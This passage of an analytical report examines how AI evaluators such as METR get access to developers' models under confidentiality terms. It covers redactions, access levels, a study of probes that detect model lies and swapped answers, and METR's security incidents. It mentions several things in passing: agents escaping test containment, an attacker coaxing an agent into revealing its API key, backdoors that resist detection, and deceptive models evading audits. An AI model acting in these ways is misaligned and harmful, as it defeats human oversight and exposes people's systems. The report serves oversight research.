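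OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 raw excerpts from the agents' chains of thought, but OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30, citing intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked each paraphrase. OpenAI also removed some figures and some context about how the main model was trained and used. METR said in its redaction statement that, apart from what the report pointed out, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

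As with GPT-5, whether a redaction changes the evaluator's conclusions is a narrow test of its importance. The missing context about training may not affect any of the seven answers, because the cause of the behaviour in training was outside the agreed scope. But a researcher trying to prevent the next incident would probably consider that context very important. A company that helps set the questions therefore also influences which redactions count as harmless.

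During the investigation, METR worked on OpenAI's premises, which let the company share a lot of sensitive material quickly and limited the risk of a leak. The two sides still needed an agreement about what METR could publish.

METR changed more in response to OpenAI's comments than it had in June. It reported making corrections and editing for structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Some of these changes may have improved the report, and METR was free to refuse any that did not concern secrets. But a company can evidently influence a report's tone even when it has no right to approve the report.

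### The cases compared

The table adds METR's October 2026 assessment of research speed at Anthropic to the engagements above.

| Engagement | Access | Who could block or redact | What the public did not get | What the evaluator said about it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, 2024–2025 | OpenAI had most problems and solutions | OpenAI could forbid disclosure of its role | The funder's identity, until December 2024 | Epoch AI called the lack of openness a mistake |
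| GPT-5, August 2025 | Model, reasoning and checklist answers | OpenAI could block publication | Checklist details, reasoning extracts, context on the interim report | No effect on conclusions or tone |
| Anthropic's sabotage report, October 2025 | Unredacted report, written answers, one interview | Anthropic reviewed METR's text | Checklist answers; training details | Redactions justified |
| Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report, March 2026 | Unredacted report and private answers | Anthropic could veto or redact | Five passages of the report; one criticism reworded | Redactions reasonable; one label wrong |
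| Anthropic's section on automated research, May 2026 | Supplementary document, survey questions, private answers | Anthropic could veto or redact | Internal evidence behind the report | No redactions to the review; Anthropic's evidence inadequate |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Internal models, reasoning and company information | Each company could redact its own information or leave silently; none could block the report | Supporting details; any withdrawals | Nothing else important to the conclusions |
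| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Final model, version with fewer safeguards, reasoning | OpenAI could block conclusions based on non-public information | Unspecified | No change to conclusions or tone; not robust oversight |
| Investigation at OpenAI, August 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts, nine researchers, six days on site | OpenAI could redact non-public information | All but 30 raw reasoning excerpts, some figures, training context | Nothing else important to the conclusions |
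| Research speed at Anthropic, October 2026 | Non-public evidence from inside the company | Anthropic could redact evidence | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | Main conclusions free to share |

The newer agreements in the table tend to leave the conclusions to METR, but progress towards openness has not been steady. OpenAI could block some of METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol a month after it gave up that power over the *Frontier Risk Report*. Readers also increasingly have to take METR's conclusions on trust as its access deepens and companies redact more.

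### Whether goodwill distorts the findings

METR doesn't depend on developers for its income. It says in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for its evaluations, and on its donation page that it refuses gifts from employees of leading AI companies. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. It does accept free use of models, which it valued at roughly $400,000 for the investigation at OpenAI alone.

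METR needs developers' cooperation and has been frank about how this affects its work. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, it acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had influenced the design of the exercise, including silent exit. It had also set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and avoided inviting obvious comparisons between the companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. After the investigation at OpenAI, METR wrote that it knew a harsh experience might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected its decisions during drafting, editing and redaction. Both times, METR added that it stood by its conclusions.

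These statements are compatible because METR stands by what it published, and most of its admissions concern what it left out or chose not to fight for. A report can be accurate in every sentence and still give readers a milder impression than the full evidence would.

Some of the omissions are more serious than others. Any careful author would drop a claim that was both poorly supported and irrelevant. Avoiding comparisons harms the public more, because a customer choosing between two developers, or an official deciding which to inspect first, needs to know whose monitoring is worse. Companies probably would not have joined an exercise that ranked them, as METR might point out, but securing their participation this way withholds some of the most useful information from the public.

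A reader commenting on METR's online summary argued that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." Events since then only partly support this, since METR has so far kept its access despite its criticism. After METR's criticism in May, Anthropic gave it access for a test of Claude Opus 5.5 and for the October assessment. In October METR also published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring and found several.

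There are two possible explanations for this. Developers may value honest criticism, or at least the credibility it brings. Alternatively, METR may have kept its criticism within limits it knew developers would tolerate. The public record doesn't show which is right, because METR has not yet published a finding that a developer's model was much more dangerous than the developer claimed. In its reviews of Anthropic's reports up to May 2026, METR criticized the reasoning but agreed with the overall estimate of risk, perhaps because the risk really was low.

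Until a harder case arises, it makes sense to give METR's criticisms more weight than its reassurances. The pressure it describes pushes towards leniency, so a criticism it published anyway is probably well founded. A reassuring conclusion could be right too, but we would also expect one if the pressure had worked.

### The engagements nobody hears about

Honest reports can mislead if the public sees only some of them. Suppose evaluators carry out 20 engagements and find a serious problem in eight. Companies let them disclose 10 of the 12 engagements that found no serious problem and two of the eight that did. The public then sees 12 engagements, of which two, or about 17%, found a serious problem, compared with 40% of all 20.

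Nobody knows how large this effect is, because measuring it would require a list of the hidden engagements. The visible ones are a narrow sample. METR lists 15 model evaluations and marks 12 as partnerships with the developer, all with OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three had no company involvement and cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. METR also acknowledges receiving access and free use of models from xAI, but no xAI model is on the list. xAI may have supported only METR's general research, but outsiders can't tell.

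A company's silent withdrawal creates the same difficulty. METR's home page lists Amazon, along with the four companies in the *Frontier Risk Report*, among those with which it has piloted risk assessments. This is not evidence that Amazon withdrew from the report, since it may have taken part in a different exercise. But readers could not tell from the published report whether a company had withdrawn.

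The option to leave is also most attractive to developers with poor monitoring, the ones readers most need to know about, because it lets them avoid an unfavourable report. Developers with good monitoring have a reason to stay, since they gain a favourable one, so the final report could make the industry look safer than it is. METR could publish the number of withdrawals without naming anyone, but with so few leading developers, people would quickly guess who had left.

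A better solution is for the company and the evaluator to agree at the start that the evaluator may announce the engagement. Anthropic did this for METR's reviews in the spring of 2026, and OpenAI let METR describe the terms of the August investigation. Neither company exposed a trade secret by doing so. If the model is unreleased, the evaluator could wait until the launch to announce the test, to avoid revealing that the model exists. Announcing the engagement would make it harder for a company to hide a bad result, because people could ask what had happened to the report.

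This still depends on the company's consent, and it doesn't cover a developer that never invites an evaluator. A legal duty to publish an annual audit, like the one Illinois will impose from 2028, would deal with both problems, because everyone would know a report was due.

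## How much evaluators must see, and whether their promises protect it

By November 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI had taken on METR as an embedded evaluator and given it access to far more confidential material than ARC had when it tested GPT-4. The extra access is worth the risk only if evaluators need the material to reach sound conclusions and can keep it safe. Researchers have begun to measure what access different audits need. METR has also published its security rules and described two occasions in 2026 when its defences fell short, which provides some evidence of how well an evaluator can protect what it receives.

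### Three levels of access

The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but leaves much of the detail open. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) tries to define "appropriate" concretely. It considers what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer tells the evaluator about it, and how long the evaluator has, and combines these into three access levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

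| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box: query the model, earlier checkpoints and a helpful-only version; read the raw chain of thought; switch safety filters off | Grey-box: fine-tune the model on the evaluator's own data; see the probabilities of output tokens and the filters' responses | White-box: read and change the model's internal state; test the filters separately from the model |
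| Information | Topics left out of the training data, the design of the safety filters, brief statements about internal tests | Detailed methods of the internal tests, settings used when the model runs | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, the thresholds at which filters act |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| When it might suit | A minor update or a low-risk model | A large jump in ability | A release decision that depends on the result |

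An evaluator at any level would need to promise confidentiality. Even at Level 1, where Charnock and colleagues describe the information as minimal, the evaluator also gets a helpful-only model, which a dishonest person could use to plan a cyberattack. The higher levels mainly increase the damage that a broken promise could do.

Output probabilities also make some tests much better. Suppose a model, answering without reasoning first, gives a dangerous one-word answer once in every 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only read answers would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With the probabilities available at Level 2, the evaluator could read the 1-in-1,000 rate from a single attempt. Fine-tuning can also uncover hidden abilities, but it leaves the evaluator with a working method for removing the model's safeguards.

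Extra time reveals fewer new secrets than extra access does, so confidentiality is a weak reason to keep tests short. Yet developers have given evaluators little time. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and no more than that with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week is too short to meet even Level 1 of the paper's standard, however much the developer shares. Developers do have commercial reasons to keep tests short, such as launch dates and the staff time needed to supervise outsiders.

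Charnock and colleagues consider Level 2 "clearly within reach" for leading developers. They think leaks are unlikely and that NDAs, restricted connections to the model and secure enclaves can deal with most of the remaining risk. They may be right, but their evidence is the use of safeguards in other industries, not data on how often AI evaluators leak. They wrote two months before the first of METR's incidents.

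The levels describe access to a model better than they describe access to a company. In October 2026, Anthropic wrote that it wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. That would require more than Level 3 access, because employees also learn from meetings, arguments and failed experiments.

The following month, this kind of access led to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR had read a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An outsider with only the public version would have had much less basis for disagreeing.

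### Which audits can trade access for data

Charnock and colleagues doubt that asking more questions can make up for a developer's refusal to show an evaluator the inside of a model. They accept that richer information can partly compensate for a short test, but they don't think one kind of access can generally replace another. For example, a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave) is very hard to find by querying the model, even for an evaluator who has all the training data.

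Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, put the question to an experiment. Their simulated auditors were small neural networks, called probes, which learned an audit task from examples with known answers. The researchers varied three resources:

- Access: how far into the audited model the probe could see. It started with the model's final answer, then saw the numerical scores behind the answer, then the hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and output), beginning with the one nearest the output.
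- Data: how many of the model's responses the probe had to work with.
- Compute: how large the probe was.

They trained probes with many combinations of these resources and compared the results. If a probe with shallow access and many responses does as well as one with deep access and few, an auditor could use more data in place of deeper access on that task. If no amount of data lets the shallow probe match the deep one, the auditor needs the deeper access.

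The table gives the main results. For the last two tasks, the score is the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen dishonest response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1.

| Task | Models audited | Effect of deeper access | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10, if the probe is fairly large |
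| Detect a developer that swaps the model's answers | 1,500 small classifiers | Score rises from 0.50 by about 0.19 in all | Helps up to about 100 queries per model, but not if the probe sees only final answers |
| Detect a language model's lies | Four language models | First visible hidden layer adds 0.13 on average; each further layer adds 0.01 or less | Adds about 0.17 without hidden layers and about 0.06 with them |

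The fairness task measures a gap between averages. If a model approves 60% of one group's loan applications and 40% of another's, the gap is 0.20. An auditor can calculate this from the model's answers alone, so they mostly need enough answers. A larger probe also reduced the error, by 0.02 to 0.10. For this task, a developer could keep its model's internals secret without harming the audit much, as long as it allowed plenty of queries.

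For the swapped answers, the auditor asks about one input and the developer returns the model's response to a different one. For example, an auditor might ask how a lending model treats a particular applicant, and the developer might send back the result for a similar applicant whom the model treated better. A bare "approve" looks the same in both cases, and probes given only final answers scored about 0.50 however much data or compute they had. Probes did better when they were also given the model's scores and hidden layers, because those still carried traces of the original input. Adding the layer nearest the input raised the probe's score by 0.05 even when it already had all the other layers. More queries would be a poor substitute for deeper access, since the developer could answer all of them dishonestly.

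Lie detection falls in between. On average, probes scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the model's hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and that layer. More data therefore made up for most of the missing access, but not all of it. Making the probe 25 times larger raised the score by at most 0.035. With the reply text alone, probes scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on a model from the French company Mistral, which was the only model for which extra data could fully replace the hidden layers.

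If one layer gives nearly all the benefit, a developer has little reason to share the others. Goyal and colleagues also compressed each layer's readings to 256 numbers so that small probes could use them. A developer could do the same to avoid revealing the layer's true width, an architectural detail it may want to keep secret.

### Why the exchange rates may not hold for leading models

These numbers are a poor guide to a test of an unreleased model. The classifiers in the first two tasks took only five inputs each and were trained on artificial data. A leading language model is far larger, and a developer that wanted to deceive an auditor would have many ways to do it besides swapping one answer for another.

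The third task used more realistic language models, with up to 72 billion parameters, but the probes still learned from artificial lies that someone had instructed the models to tell. When Goyal and colleagues tried the probes on other kinds of lies, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When the lie consisted of a model changing its normal answer under pressure, probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. Training on more transcripts often made the probes slightly worse at detecting unfamiliar lies, probably because they had become too specialised.

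Safety evaluators worry most about a model that deceives people without being told to. They have few confirmed examples of that to train a probe on, so a high score on instructed lies is weak evidence that the probe would catch uninstructed ones.

The word "compute" could also mislead. In this study it means the size of the auditor's probe, but in a test of dangerous abilities it usually means how long the evaluator can run the model. UK AISI's hacking tests showed that running time can matter a lot, so a developer shouldn't cite the study's small gains from compute as a reason to limit an evaluator's use of the model.

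None of the three tasks measures a model's capabilities, the main subject of most engagements under NDA. The simulated auditors also worked from fixed sets of responses, while a human evaluator can read one answer before deciding what to ask next and may get more out of each query. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their curves don't represent all audits, and treat their scores as a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve with given resources, since a better method might do more.

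The method is more useful than the numbers. A developer with full access to its own model could run the same kind of experiment for each question it wants outsiders to answer, and publish the results. Evaluators could then show evidence that they need specific secrets, whereas now both sides argue mostly from intuition.

The results also bear on how many evaluators should receive deep access. Goyal and colleagues contrast a few embedded evaluators, who see a great deal, with a larger group of outside auditors, who see less but are more independent. Suppose each evaluator with deep access had a 2% chance of a serious leak in a given year. With ten such evaluators, the chance of at least one serious leak that year would be about 18%, if their leaks were unrelated. It would make sense to give deep access to a few evaluators and let many others carry out audits that work well without it, such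 as the fairness task.

### How METR guards what it receives

METR uses codenames and six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted within METR, to prevent leaks. Staff put the level at the start of document and chat channel names, so nobody has to remember how secret something is. For each evaluation, METR also makes a separate copy of its software that only the people on that evaluation can open. Otherwise, colleagues could learn from a change to the shared code that a new model had arrived.

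The policy warns staff about leaks that the drafter of an NDA would probably not think of. A screen outside a meeting room may display the name of a confidential meeting. People in the next room may hear through the wall. Even a small bet by an employee on a public prediction market could reveal inside knowledge.

METR also uses technical controls. Its central login system accepts only FIDO2, a login standard that uses cryptographic keys instead of passwords, so a thief can't get in with a stolen password alone. Most services accept logins only from devices METR has approved, and METR's computers run only approved programs. Monitoring software looks for signs of an intrusion and escalates any alert not resolved within 12 hours. METR also obtained SOC 2 Type I certification, in which an outside auditor examines the design of a company's security controls at a particular date. A Type I examination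 doesn't establish that the controls work over time.

METR described these measures as they stood on 17 February 2026. An attacker stole one of its keys in March.

### The two incidents of 2026

METR (2026) reported on 31 August that a researcher with no access to sensitive material had been running AI agents on a personal rented server. Anyone on the internet could reach the server's login page, and a Google login was supposed to keep strangers out. But AI had written much of the software, and a flaw in it switched off the login check without warning. The server stayed open for several days.

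METR suspects that the attacker found it by searching lists of newly registered websites. The attacker then asked one of the agents to reveal its API key, a code that lets software use a developer's models, and set up a way to return. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to consume about $600,000 worth of credits.

METR was slow to notice, partly because its own tests use models heavily and produce many error messages. A bill and a spending limit would have warned an ordinary customer, but the developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR received no bill and could not set a limit on the key.

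The key worked only for publicly available models, so the attacker learned no secrets. METR informed the developer, and the security consultancy Calif checked its findings.

The second incident came closer to exposing confidential material. In early May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it. The hackers appeared to want money and may also have wanted access to leading models. They used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses, tried to log in with passwords stolen elsewhere, and sent deceptive messages to staff.

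At about the same time, METR's public website for reading test transcripts had a bug that would have let visitors read unpublished results in its database. METR had accidentally included some sensitive model output in that database. METR's definition of sensitive output covers the outputs of private models and hidden chains of thought.

An independent security researcher found the bug and reported it to METR, which took the connection offline and paid a reward. The hackers had already probed the same connection in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or reached any non-public data. After the first warning, METR had shut the connection down for a few days as a precaution, then restored it without noticing the bug.

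METR fairly calls both incidents near-misses. In May, its rules for separating sensitive data had already failed, and the material stayed secret because the hackers missed the problem and a friendly researcher spotted it. METR has since hired a head of security, separated its public websites from its internal systems and tightened its rules on using its keys on personal equipment.

The account is METR's own, and METR made minor wording changes after showing it to several of the AI companies it works with. It is still unusually frank. An evaluator that didn't disclose its near-misses would look safer than METR but might not be.

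Companies that test AI are attractive targets because they may hold keys to several developers' models. Brinsa (2026), in *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing*, describes an intrusion in October at Comet, which makes software for testing AI applications. The intruder used a key from an inactive account to obtain 29 more. Comet learned of the intrusion when an AI provider noticed unusual activity.

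An evaluator can also cause harm without leaking anything. According to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026), the security company Irregular operated the test environments involved in incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each disclosed. A duty of confidentiality is not meant to prevent the damage done when an agent escapes a test and attacks a stranger's computer, so a contract would need separate rules on how the evaluator must contain the model.

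### What a lawsuit can and cannot do

The hackers who probed METR in May had not signed an NDA. An NDA can protect against hackers only indirectly, by giving the evaluator a reason to spend more on security. OpenAI's published clause does this by requiring the evaluator to take all reasonably necessary steps to protect OpenAI's information. Under such a clause, an evaluator that put sensitive output in a publicly reachable database might have broken its contract even if nobody took the data.

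After a serious leak, the developer could sue the evaluator but probably could not recover its losses. METR wrote in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its main workstreams could make good use of about $5 million in 2026. It has since raised about $71 million in commitments, as of August. But Reuters reported in October that AI companies were seeking valuations of a trillion dollars or more when they go public. A leak that reduced a trillion-dollar company's value by 0.01% would cost it $100 million, more than METR had raised in those months.

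Once a claim for damages exceeds what an evaluator can pay, making it larger does not deter the evaluator further. Anthropic's standard supplier contract sets no limit on liability for breaches of confidentiality, but for a small non-profit, owing $10 billion is little different in practice from owing $100 million. A large consulting firm could pay more, which might lead developers to prefer such firms even when a specialist would do a better evaluation.

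No developer appears to have publicly sued an AI evaluator for breaking an NDA. Technology companies certainly do go to court over secrets, but the cases that have become public involve rivals and people who changed jobs:

- In September 2025, according to Claims Journal's *Musk’s xAI Accuses Rival OpenAI of Stealing Trade Secrets* (2025), xAI alleged that OpenAI had hired away its employees to learn about its source code and data centres.
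- Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025) reports a similar dispute. Scale AI said that a former employee had downloaded more than 100 confidential documents and shared them with Mercor, his new employer.
- In July 2026 the start-up Runlayer sued the software company Rippling. According to the OECD's *Runlayer Sues Rippling for Alleged Theft of AI MCP Gateway Technology* (2026), Runlayer alleged that Rippling had misused confidential access to its source code and product plans to build a nearly identical product.

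The last of these is closest to what a developer might fear from an evaluator, since Runlayer says it gave the access willingly. But Rippling sells software, while METR has no chatbot that would benefit from OpenAI's training methods.

The lack of lawsuits is only mild evidence that evaluators keep their promises. There are few evaluators, most of their work under NDA is recent, and a developer might settle a dispute quietly to avoid drawing attention to the leak.

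An evaluator would find it even harder to prove that a developer had misused its tests. Training a model on secret questions raises its score, but the score could also rise because the model has improved. Epoch AI withheld the solutions to part of FrontierMath to check for this, and even then the gap between the score OpenAI reported and the one Epoch measured had innocent explanations.

### The threat of losing access

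A developer that suspects an evaluator of a breach can stop inviting it, which is quicker than suing and requires no proof. Other developers might then do the same. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, so access is the most valuable thing a developer can take away from it.

AI developers can refuse access even to a government body. In September 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026), Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. There is no suggestion that the institute had leaked anything.

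METR has acknowledged that its need for good relationships with companies affects its decisions, including how hard it argues over redactions. An organisation that gives up some criticism to preserve a relationship would presumably also work hard to avoid a leak. The threat of exclusion from future evaluations is therefore a stronger deterrent than damages that METR could never pay. But it also discourages unwelcome findings, because a developer can withhold the next invitation over a finding or a leak without saying which.

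So far, developers have been willing to forgive carelessness. Anthropic gave METR employee-like access six weeks after METR published its account of the two incidents, and OpenAI named METR as an embedded assessor the following month. The companies may have judged that an evaluator that reports its own mistakes is safer than one that hides them.

The threat of not being invited back works less well on individuals. An evaluator who is about to take a job at a rival developer has little to lose if their old employer loses access. Charnock and colleagues point out that people who review several companies can also carry know-how from one to another by accident, which codenames and encrypted laptops don't prevent.

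Developers' discussions with evaluators have included two possible measures against this risk, according to one of Reuters' sources. One would bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If the bar applied to whole organisations, METR could not work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI at once. If it applied to individuals, METR would need separate teams, and fewer people could compare the two companies from direct experience.

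The other measure is to have the developer's employees observe the evaluators while they work. That could deter someone from copying files, but it would also show the company what the evaluators suspected before they had gathered their evidence. Staff might also speak less openly in an interview if a colleague is watching. Reviewing access logs after the evaluation would catch much of the same misconduct with less interference, although neither method can stop evaluators from remembering what they saw.
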